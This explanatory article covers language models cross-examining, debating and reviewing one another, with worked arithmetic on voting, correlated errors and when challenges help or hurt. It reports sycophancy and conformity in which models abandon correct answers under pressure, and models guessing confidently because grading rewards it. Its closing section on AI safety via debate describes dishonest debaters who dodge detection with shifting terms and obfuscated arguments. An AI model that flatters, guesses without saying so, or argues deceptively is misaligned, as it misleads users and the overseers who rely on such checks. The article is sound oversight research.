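# Language models that question one another to expose weaknesses

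## How language models question one another, and what self-checking is

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written prompts with text of its own. Researchers and developers have these models question each other, hoping that one will expose another's mistakes. Names for the practice include cross-examination, peer review and debate. One model may question another about a single statement, write exam questions on its weak subjects, or criticise its draft before anyone uses it.

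In an example from *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model states that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, and a second model checks the statement by asking four questions. It asks who the Greek god of marriage is, what Zeus's wife is called, whether Hera has any connection with marriage, and whether any other gods do. The first model answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, that Zeus's wife is Hera, that Hera is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family, and that Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia are also connected with marriage. After one follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the second model concludes that the original statement was incorrect.

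Nobody looked anything up, so all the evidence against the claim came from the model that had made it. The case is also less clear-cut than it first appears, because Hera is the goddess of marriage and the third answer alone would have supported the claim. A contradiction proves that at least one of two statements is wrong but not which one, so the second model still had to judge between them.

Cohen and colleagues borrow their terms from the courtroom. The examiner is the model that asks the questions, and the examinee is the model that made the claim. In a cross-examination, the examiner asks a series of questions, each depending on earlier answers, to check whether the claim is consistent with the examinee's other statements. They reason that a false claim will probably conflict with other statements from the same model. By the same reasoning, the examiner would not detect a model's errors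 if they were all consistent with one another.

### Why a wrong answer can look like a right one

Cross-examination is useful partly because a language model's wrong answers usually don't look wrong. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that a language model produces text piece by piece, by predicting what plausibly comes next, and does not retrieve verified facts. This process produces both accurate and invented sentences, which are equally fluent, with no reliable signal to tell them apart. Researchers call the invented ones hallucinations. Many assistants now search the web or run code, which removes some errors, but a model can still misread a page it has found or write code that runs and gives the wrong result.

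Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular assistants what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered with a mathematical-sounding term, Claude with an investment fund, and DeepSeek with a kind of group purchase. All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know. The paper explains such errors partly by the fact that some information, such as birthdays, follows no pattern from which a model could work it out, and partly by how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it scores better by guessing, as a student does in a multiple-choice exam graded the same way. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing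 would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

A language model's wording rarely shows that it is guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models factual questions and found that most of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

The problem grows when models act on what they write. An agent is a language model with a role, and often with tools and a memory, so that it can act over several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds to this definition that an agent pursues goals with little or no human oversight. Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how one hallucination can become an accepted premise for every agent that reads it, causing failures that are hard to detect. This raises two questions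 about any scheme in which models question one another: does it make answers more reliable than a single model checking itself would, and when do the models strengthen each other's errors?

### What the questioning is for

In the Hera exchange, the examiner questions the examinee about one claim and then judges whether the claim is true. The examiner succeeds if it rejects false claims and accepts true ones. It does not have to supply the right answer, although the right name does emerge in the Hera example. Cohen and colleagues note that one model can play both parts under different prompts. The examiner then knows nothing that the examinee does not, which makes the arrangement a borderline case of self-checking.

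Peer probing tests a model as a whole, by having another model write new questions aimed at its suspected weaknesses. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) runs this as a tournament. The questioner writes a question, a reference answer and a procedure for checking the answer, and the answerer sees only the question. The questioner knows how its opponent did in earlier rounds, so it can return to subjects where the opponent made mistakes. Three other models, which do not compete, first vote on whether the question is sound, and reject it if any one of them votes against it. If the question passes, they grade the answer by majority vote. The questioner scores when a sound question draws a wrong answer. It loses a point when the judges reject its question, because otherwise the easiest way to stump another model would be to write a muddled question.

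Questioning can also be used to improve an answer before anyone relies on it. In peer review, one model assesses, criticises or grades another's answer. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) applies this method to medical questions: several models answer separately and write out their reasoning, each assesses the others' reasoning, and the system combines these reviews to select the most credible line of reasoning, from which it produces the final answer. In multi-agent debate, the models answer, read each other's answers and arguments, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote or a separate judge may then settle any remaining disagreement. In both methods, the same model may act as author and critic. Either method succeeds only if the final answer is correct more often than it would have been without the exchange, however good the criticism is.

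Readers can easily mistake a result about one of these purposes for a result about another. A model may be good at detecting false claims but unable to give the correct answer. It may also answer hard questions well but be poor at writing them.

### Self-checking and voting

The simplest way to seek a more reliable answer is self-checking, in which a model reviews its own answer without help from another model or an outside source. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes two common versions. In the shorter one, the model answers, then receives the question and its answer again with an instruction to revise. In the longer one, the model writes an explicit critique of its answer before revising, then uses that critique to guide the revision. A test that also gives the model search results, the results of running its code, or input from a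 human or a second model is no longer a test of self-checking, because any improvement may come from the outside information.

Every revision has one of four outcomes. A wrong answer becomes correct, a correct answer becomes wrong, a correct answer stays correct, or a wrong answer stays wrong (possibly as a different wrong answer). Only the changes between right and wrong affect the score:

accuracy after − accuracy before = share of answers turned from wrong to correct − share turned from correct to wrong

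If a second look at 100 answers repairs eight and spoils five, accuracy rises by three percentage points, although thirteen answers changed sides.

The main argument for bringing in a peer is that a model reviewing its own work may have the same gaps it had when writing it. The strength of this argument depends on the peer. In a same-model team, every member is a copy of one model and had the same training, so a mixed team of different models is more likely to include one that knows what another does not. However, even different models may have learned from much the same text and so make correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same items more often than chance would predict.

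In independent sampling with a vote, the developer draws several separate answers to the same question and takes the most common one. No model reviews the answers. When a single model supplies them all, with a setting that lets its replies vary, the method is also called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The paper's premise is that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. The samples do not interact, so they can all run at the same time.

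*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a vote can find the correct answer even when a model is right in only 30% of its attempts, provided that the wrong answers scatter. Suppose three out of ten samples give the correct answer, 42, and the other seven give seven different numbers. Then 42 wins. If five of those seven had agreed on 36, the vote would have picked 36, and its lead of five votes to three would have made the wrong answer look fairly convincing.

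Asking a model the same question several times can be useful even when no answer appears more often than the others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have thought the model knew the date, but the disagreement among the three shows that it was guessing.

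Voting works only when matching answers can be counted. Two essays, or two reviews of the same manuscript, will hardly ever match word for word, and *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) notes that a majority vote is undefined for such free-form output. A variant called Universal Self-Consistency has a language model judge which responses agree. This makes the method usable for prose, but it requires trusting one more model.

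Voting is an important standard of comparison because peer questioning takes a lot of computation. Three models that each answer once and then revise twice make nine calls in total, and the later calls take more computation than the first because each model must also read what the others wrote. Cross-examination likewise takes repeated queries to both parties, which Cohen and colleagues list among its limitations. With the computation used for that debate, a developer could draw nine or more separate answers from one comparable model and take a vote. If the debate beats a single answer but only ties with the nine-answer vote, the gain probably came from the extra computation rather than from the models reading each other's work. Researchers can test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to measure what that part contributes. Here they would keep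 the number of answers the same, remove the exchange of arguments, and see whether accuracy falls.

### Precision, recall and accuracy

Suppose that an examiner tests 100 claims, of which 20 are false. The numbers here are invented.

| | Examiner rejects | Examiner accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True claims | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of rejected claims that really are false, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. It indicates how far a user can trust a rejection. Recall is the share of all false claims that the examiner rejects, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The examiner was right about 15 false claims and 70 true ones, so its accuracy is 85%. Some studies combine precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, called F1, which is about 67% for this table.

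Accuracy alone can be misleading. An examiner that accepted every claim without asking anything would reach 80% accuracy on this set but catch no errors. One that rejected every claim would have perfect recall but only 20% precision.

Precision also depends on how often the examinee is wrong. The same examiner catches 75% of false claims and wrongly rejects one true claim in eight. If it checks 100 claims from a much weaker model, 60 of them false, it rejects 45 false claims and 5 true ones. Its precision rises from 60% to 90% and its accuracy falls to 80%, although the examiner is no better or worse. High precision measured on an error-prone model is therefore a poor guide to how the same examiner would do on a strong one.

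Accuracy can also mean the share of a model's answers that are correct. In the table, the examinee's accuracy is 80% and the examiner's is 85%. For anyone who wants better answers, the examinee's accuracy after the questioning matters most.

### Two ways a challenge can go wrong

A challenge can miss a false claim if the examiner asks the wrong questions or the examinee gives false answers that are consistent with one another. This happened to five claims in the table. A missed error doesn't make the answers worse, but a user or another agent may trust them more because they passed a check.

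A challenge can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The examiner in the table rejected 15 wrong answers and ten correct ones. Suppose the examinee reconsiders all 25. It corrects six of the wrong answers, since being told that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one, and abandons eight of the correct ones. Its total falls from 80 correct answers to 78, even though 85% of the examiner's verdicts were right.

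Models may give way too easily when challenged. Sharpton and colleagues describe sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradiction, which they trace to training that rewards helpful-seeming responses. A challenge from another model reaches the examinee as text in a prompt, much as a user's objection would, so models may well defer to it in the same way. A model may even change its answer only because its peers gave a different one, without being given an argument, which researchers call conformity. Conformity helps when the peers are right, but when they share an error, the one model that had the correct answer may give it up, leaving the whole team with the wrong answer.

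## Theory of when questioning by peers can help

### Voting and shared errors

The easiest case to analyse is when the checkers never communicate. Suppose three models each judge whether an answer is right, each is correct 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is correct when all three are (0.8³ = 51.2%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), so it is right 89.6% of the time, almost ten percentage points more often than a single checker.

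Suppose the three checkers share one judgement on half of the items, perhaps because they learned that material from the same web pages. Each is still correct 80% of the time, but on the shared half the vote only repeats one opinion three times. The majority's accuracy becomes 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8%, so half of the benefit of voting is lost. Extra checkers recover little of it. Five would reach 87.1%, and no number could pass 90%, because they would all still be wrong on the shared half 20% of the time.

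Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that a majority vote grows more reliable as voters are added, provided that their errors are independent and each voter is right more often than not. Krishna Ladha, in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), proved that a majority can still be more accurate than its average member when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is low enough. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) argues that language models violate Condorcet's assumption of independence because they learn from similar text, and reports that when three different models disagreed, the minority was right in about a quarter of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence of correlation, because even among three independent models that are each right 80% of the time, a lone dissenter would be right in 20% of the splits.

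A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of opinions. Suppose n checkers each give a score with variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n−1) covariances of size ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent scores would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

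m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Five checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a hundred checkers would be worth fewer than two independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for models' right-or-wrong votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to nine model judges and finds that they amount to two effective votes.

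*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula holds exactly for raw errors only if the checkers' errors have equal variance. The formula also describes an average score, while the accuracy of a majority vote depends on whether shared errors tend to involve two checkers or all of them. Suppose three checkers are each wrong on 20 items out of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. If all three are wrong on 12 items and exactly one is wrong on another 24, the majority is right 88% of the time. If all three are wrong on 4 items and exactly two are wrong on another 24, the majority is right only 72% of the time, below the 80% that each checker achieves alone. Both teams have the same accuracy per member and the same correlation, and therefore the same effective number of 1.5.

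### When a challenge pays

Unlike a vote, a challenge may change individual answers, and whether it does more good than harm depends heavily on how many were right to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and that half of all flagged answers then flip between right and wrong.

| Per 100 answers | 80 right at the start | 95 right at the start |
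|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 12 | 3 |
| Right answers flagged | 8 | 9.5 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 6 | 1.5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 4 | 4.75 |
| Net change | +2 | −3.25 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. It does harm in the second because a strong model makes few errors, so the reviewer has little to correct and many right answers it could wrongly change.

For the general condition, let a be the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

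net change = (1−a)c − as

and the challenge pays when

c / s > a / (1−a)

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives this condition for any second model call. In the example, c is 0.3 and s is 0.05, so the left side is 6, and the challenge helps only if the starting accuracy is below 6/7, or about 86%. The right side is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a reviewer that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers the score even if it corrects every error.

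The same condition sets a minimum for precision, the share of flags that are justified. If models abandon flagged right answers at the same rate as they correct flagged wrong ones, more than half of the flags must be justified. If they abandon right answers more readily, the minimum is higher. In the previous section's invented example, it is two-thirds, but the examiner's precision was only 60%.

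Reitich's own data include results from two small open models that each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2, the stronger model, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers after reading Mistral's work but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected all 81. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after reading Llama 3.2's solutions, which is less than two points above what Llama 3.2 had achieved alone.

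Self-checking obeys the same arithmetic. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked both kinds of change in 29 open models. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its errors and spoiled 5.4% of its right answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its errors but spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. The smaller model was much more destructive, yet it gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost 1.1. The larger model had started at 89% and the smaller one at 17%. (That start is suspiciously low. Another group measured about 74% for the same model on problems from the same collection, so the second pass probably repaired faults in the first that had little to do with mathematics.)

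The same limit applies when the challenge is repeated. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula in which accuracy approaches a fixed level over successive rounds. If c and s stay the same from round to round, that level is c/(c+s), the break-even accuracy. Over repeated rounds, the reviewer in the table would move both an 80% model and a 95% model towards 86%. In practice the rates would probably change, since the errors that remain after several rounds are likely to be the hard ones.

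A developer can make questioning more likely to help by challenging only doubtful answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a vote of three samples with a separate debate between two agents, using Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require several facts. On the 74 questions where all three samples differed, debate was right on 16 that the vote got wrong and wrong on 2 that the vote got right. On the 127 questions where all three samples agreed, the figures were 17 and 18.

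The paper treats disagreement as a sign that debate is safe. Much of that safety comes from the vote's low starting accuracy on disputed questions. The vote was right on only about 12 of the 74 disputed questions, compared with about 66 of the unanimous ones, so debate had few right answers to overturn. With a second model, Ministral 3 8B, debate lost about half of the vote's few right answers on disputed questions but still gained more than it lost. Challenging only disputed answers misses confident mistakes. For Llama, all three samples had agreed on the wrong answer for 17 of the 47 questions that debate corrected.

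### Debate as an exchange of answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proposes a theory of how c and s might arise when models read one another's answers. Each agent holds a number of counts for every possible answer, like coloured balls in an urn. An agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. The paper calls this probability the agent's belief in that answer. In each round, every agent reads all the answers, including its own, and adds one count for each.

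Take five such agents. On average, three of their answers are right and two are wrong, so each agent's counts go from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4, and its belief stays at 60%. A lucky round with five right answers would raise the belief to 80%, and an unlucky one with a single right answer would lower it to 40%, but over all possible rounds the rises and falls cancel. In general, an agent with A counts and belief p can expect Np right answers from N agents like itself, so its expected belief after the round is

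(Ap + Np) / (A + N) = p

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. A single debate can move the models toward or away from the right answer, but their expected belief in it does not rise from one round to the next.

Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when it leaves the agents' expected belief in the correct answer unchanged. Before any exchange, five independent agents with a belief of 60% produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. After one round, they all share a new belief determined by their first answers, and a vote is correct only 66.7% of the time, because mostly wrong first answers lower every agent's belief at once. In this model, it is therefore best to vote before the debate.

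The result depends on strong assumptions: agents respond only to how many peers gave each answer, not to their reasons; they give every answer the same weight; and each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. The last assumption holds for identical copies that all read each other. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own answers, so the theory predicts no average gain from self-checking either. If agents form a ring or a line and see only their neighbours, their beliefs can diverge, and the proof no longer applies to each agent. If the team mixes different models, individual beliefs may change, but the team's pooled belief stays flat as long as all agents read each other and hold the same total number of counts.

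Choi and colleagues compared the prediction with the average accuracy of real agents over five rounds. It held well on some tests, such as one on sentence completion, where Qwen2.5-7B agents stayed at 79%. But the same agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The urn model does not explain a steady decline, in which more answers turn from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

To raise the expected belief in the right answer, a designer has to give right answers more influence than wrong ones or bring in information that the agents lacked. Choi and colleagues tested the first approach by freezing any agent that had reached the right answer. In a five-round debate on formal logic, accuracy rose from 50% to 68%. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires the answer key.

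Confidence might substitute for the key. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the urn model but let a confident answer add more counts than a hesitant one. They prove that expected belief then rises, provided that confident answers are more often right. If right answers counted double in the example above, an average round would leave each agent with counts of 9 and 4, a belief of 69%. This condition is hard to meet because models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues had to train their agents to report confidence accurately and to use the confidence others reported, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the same gain from ordinary models that are only prompted to say how sure they are.

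They also tried starting the debate from more varied answers, by drawing ten and keeping five that differed from one another. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91%, but the updating during the debate was still flat.

Questioning helps more dependably when it brings in new information. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) applies the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, to debates in which each round depends only on the previous round's outputs. Rewriting a message can't add information about its source, so the agents in such a debate can't learn more about the evidence than their first answers contained. This limit doesn't apply if the agents receive a search result, the output of a program or another look at the documents. Nor does it apply when every prompt repeats the full evidence, as happens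 in many ordinary debates. Even when the information is limited in this way, agents may still become more accurate by making better use of what they have, for instance by noticing a slip in a calculation. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives each agent different evidence from the start, so that each has something to tell the others.

The urn model ignores the reasons models give for their answers. If sound arguments persuade models more than unsound ones do, right answers gain influence even without confidence scores. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the flat-belief result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and others, who treat debate as joint inference about an underlying idea and prove that it beats a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a peer's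 message does. Which one better describes a given team depends largely on whether its members change their answers more often in response to good arguments than bad ones, which only experiments can show.

A cross-examiner can also ask for statements that nobody has made yet, such as an intermediate step or a consequence of the claim, and check them. This gives it another advantage over the agents in the urn model, which only counts answers.

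### How a majority draws in the rest

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) explains why a team of similar models may settle on its first majority view, whether right or wrong. In the paper's framework, a model infers an underlying idea, or latent concept, from the prompt and bases its answer on that idea. Peers' answers serve as further clues. The model's support for each idea is the support it would have without peers, multiplied by one factor for each peer's answer. Each factor reflects how well that answer fits the idea.

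Repeated answers can have a large effect because their factors multiply. Suppose a model working alone favours the right idea by 4 to 1, then reads five answers that each fit a wrong idea twice as well as the right one. The five factors multiply to 32, so the model now favours the wrong idea by 8 to 1. If all five answers came from copies of one model with the same misconception, they should have counted as roughly one answer, which would have left the odds at about 2 to 1 in favour of the right idea. A model that updates in this way mistakes correlated answers for independent evidence. Using the effective number of opinions corrects this mistake.

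Estornell and Liu prove that in a team of identical models, the chance that a round of debate changes the favoured idea approaches zero as the team grows. They also prove that the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more of its members share a misconception. They warn that adding different models may not help much, because these are likely to share the misconception. Their remedies include dropping near-duplicate answers before the next round, so that repeated answers have less influence. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses physics-inspired theories of social behaviour to predict that a team moves abruptly to a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the models' initial bias and on the randomness of their replies.

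Mixing models of unequal ability does not always help. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, take Estornell and Liu to predict that it does, and report results against this. On a test of general knowledge, a vote among one Llama-3.1-8B and two weaker Mistral-7B agents was right 40% of the time before debate and 28% after. A team with one agent each from GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral gained 5.6 points on the same test. These results don't refute the theorem about identical models, which is only that large teams of copies stop changing their answers. A weaker partner may well prompt a model to change its answer, but the change can be for the worse.

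The order in which people decide also matters. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch studied people who decide one after another. Each has a private clue and sees what earlier people chose, but not their clues. Suppose each clue is right 80% of the time and people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. If the first two people choose the same option, the third should follow them even if their own clue points the other way, because two earlier choices outweigh one clue. Everyone after that is in the same position, so an informational cascade forms and the later clues never come to light.

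With these numbers, the first two people both choose correctly 72% of the time and both choose wrongly 12% of the time. Otherwise they differ, and the process in effect starts again. The line therefore settles on the wrong option in 0.12/0.84, or about 14%, of cases, however long it grows. Five people who voted on their private clues would be wrong only 6% of the time. The cascade does worse even when everyone in it chooses sensibly, because people see earlier choices but not the clues behind them. The same loss occurs when one agent passes the next a conclusion without its grounds. Collecting every agent's answer before any of them reads another's means that each answer still reflects that agent's own evidence.

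### What questions can reveal that reading cannot

The theories above concern models that read one another's answers. Computer scientists have a separate body of theory about asking questions, with much more encouraging results. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

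A well-known example uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. A verifier who can't tell red from green doubts that the balls differ. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, randomly swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. A prover who sees the colours always knows. A bluffer has to guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. A written statement couldn't convince the verifier in this way, because a liar could have written the same one. The questions work because the prover can't foresee them.

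A verifier can catch a false claim more easily by questioning two provers who cannot confer than by questioning one. Suppose someone claims that three colours are enough to colour a certain map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks for the colours of the countries on either side. A single prover can avoid getting caught by always naming two different colours. With two provers, the verifier asks the first for both colours and the second for just one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know which border the first was asked about, so its answers amount to one fixed colouring. If the claim is false, that colouring gives at least one pair of neighbouring countries the same colour. When the verifier picks their border, the first prover must either give matching colours or contradict the second prover's colouring on at least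 one of the two countries, and the verifier has at least an even chance of having asked the second prover about that country. For a map with 100 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the lie, and the provers have less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

Complexity theory measures how much questioning helps by which problems it lets a fast verifier settle. A verifier that only reads a written proof can settle the problems in the class NP, for which every "yes" has a reasonably short proof. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier that questions one prover can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, such as who wins certain games of strategy. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved soon afterwards that a verifier that questions two provers kept apart from each other can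 settle every problem in NEXP, where a proof may be exponentially long and so too long for the verifier to read. Their method uses subtler questions than the map example, since picking borders at random would almost never find a single fault in a map that large.

### Debate and cross-examination between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei brought these ideas to AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their method, two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. This differs from the multi-agent debate discussed above, in which the agents have no opposing interests and may agree with each other.

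In theory, questioning by peers can help a judge because each debater can point to the weakest part of the other's case. In a dispute about a chess position, for example, one debater proposes a move, the other gives the reply that it thinks refutes the move, and so on, until the judge has to assess only the end of a single line of play. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle any question in PSPACE. In a small experiment, they had two programs argue about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels one at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was 88.9% accurate with six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels. The debaters could not fake the pixels, a safeguard that is missing when debaters argue in words.

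Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). In trials with human debaters, they had found that a dishonest debater could avoid being caught by using vague terms and changing their meaning when challenged. They therefore let a debater question a copy of its opponent, restored from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what the opponent has said since, so the two are like the provers in separate rooms, and a shifting definition shows up as a contradiction. In theory, this expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

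These theorems don't carry over directly to present language models. They assume perfect play, and a real honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can build a long chain of plausible steps where neither side can locate the error. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), designed a debate in which the honest side needs about as much computation as its opponent, but only under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is. The proofs also require a judge that never errs on the simple steps, but a language model judge does, and every right answer it rejects counts towards s in the break-even condition.

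The greatest obstacle to questioning by peers is probably that many factual errors don't contradict anything else a model says. Two-prover proofs work even if lying provers agree on a story beforehand, because the verifier asks about a problem in which any false story must contain a contradiction. Calculations and code are often similar, since a mistake in them has consequences that an examiner can test. But a model can get a birthday wrong without contradicting itself, and two copies that learned the same wrong date can agree on it through any number of questions.

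## Experiments in which one model cross-examines another's claim

### How the original experiment worked

The Hera exchange followed a fixed procedure that Cohen and colleagues ran on thousands of claims. In the first stage, setup, the examiner reads its instructions and the claim, then writes some questions, which the examinee answers one at a time. In the second, the examiner reads the answers and states whether it has follow-up questions. If it does, the examinee answers those too, and this stage repeats until the examiner has no more questions or reaches a limit of five turns. In the third, the examiner must call the claim correct or incorrect. Any other reply counts as a rejection, and the examiner gave no clear verdict in 9% to 15% of examinations.

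Each prompt includes the earlier exchange, so the examinee can fit its answers to its original claim. An examiner would test the claim better by questioning a fresh copy of the examinee whose prompt left out the claim, much as Barnes and Christiano did in their version of debate.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four collections. LAMA has simple facts to complete, such as the country where a place lies. TriviaQA has trivia questions, Natural Questions has queries from real users, and PopQA has many questions about obscure people and works. The examinee answered from memory and phrased its answer as a claim. The researchers compared each claim with a reference answer and checked by hand every claim their software marked wrong.

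GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA-7B, a small open model. All three models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

The simplest alternative was to ask the model whether it was sure. Another was to tell it in advance to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, with or without examples of questions it couldn't answer. For GPT-3 and LLaMA, Cohen and colleagues also used the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. They rejected claims whose probability was below a cut-off, which they chose to give the best F1 on separate questions.

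### How well it caught false claims

Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18% to 23% of its false claims, depending on the question set. Having GPT-3 cross-examine itself once caught 65% to 70% of them (recall), and 71% to 82% of the claims it rejected were false (precision). Cohen and colleagues also ran each examination three times with different follow-up questions and rejected a claim if at least two of the three runs rejected it. This raised recall to 71% to 78% and precision to 79% to 83%. ChatGPT did better still when it examined itself, with F1 scores of 79% to 85% after the vote.

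The table gives F1 scores for the other two pairings. The "Reject all" column shows what an examiner would score by rejecting every claim without asking anything. This score depends only on the share of claims that were false.

| Question set | False claims (%) | Reject all | "Are you sure?" | One examination, no follow-ups | One examination | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3 examines GPT-3** | | | | | | |
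| LAMA | 20.2 | 33.6 | 28.9 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | 25.8 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Natural Questions | 49.9 | 66.6 | 32.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| PopQA | 56.1 | 71.9 | 34.8 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| **ChatGPT examines LLaMA** | | | | | | |
| LAMA | 46.1 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 78.1 |
| TriviaQA | 51.6 | 68.1 | 44.8 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 66.2 | 79.7 | 24.8 | 70.7 | 71.7 | 78.7 |
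| PopQA | 75.1 | 85.8 | 23.9 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.5 |

Cross-examination was most useful when the examinee was usually right. On LAMA, the voted verdicts on GPT-3's claims were correct about 92% of the time, compared with 80% for accepting every claim. On PopQA, where most of LLaMA's claims were false, the vote of three wrongly rejected about 31% of the true claims, and its verdicts were correct about 75% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been correct just as often and had a higher F1.

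Cohen and colleagues conclude that follow-up questions are important, because F1 for GPT-3 on Natural Questions falls from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. But the 78.0 comes from a vote over three examinations, and the 68.3 almost certainly comes from a single one, because the repeated examinations differed only in their follow-up questions. One examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so the follow-ups added only 0.2 points on this dataset. Across the eight rows of the table, follow-ups added between 0.2 and 3.9 points, and the vote added between 3.3 and 9.5.

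For GPT-3, follow-up questions raised precision by two to five points but slightly lowered recall on three of the four sets. They seem to have helped mainly by stopping the examiner from rejecting true claims. Repetition and voting gave the larger gain, so an obvious alternative to test is asking the original question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Cohen and colleagues did not include this baseline.

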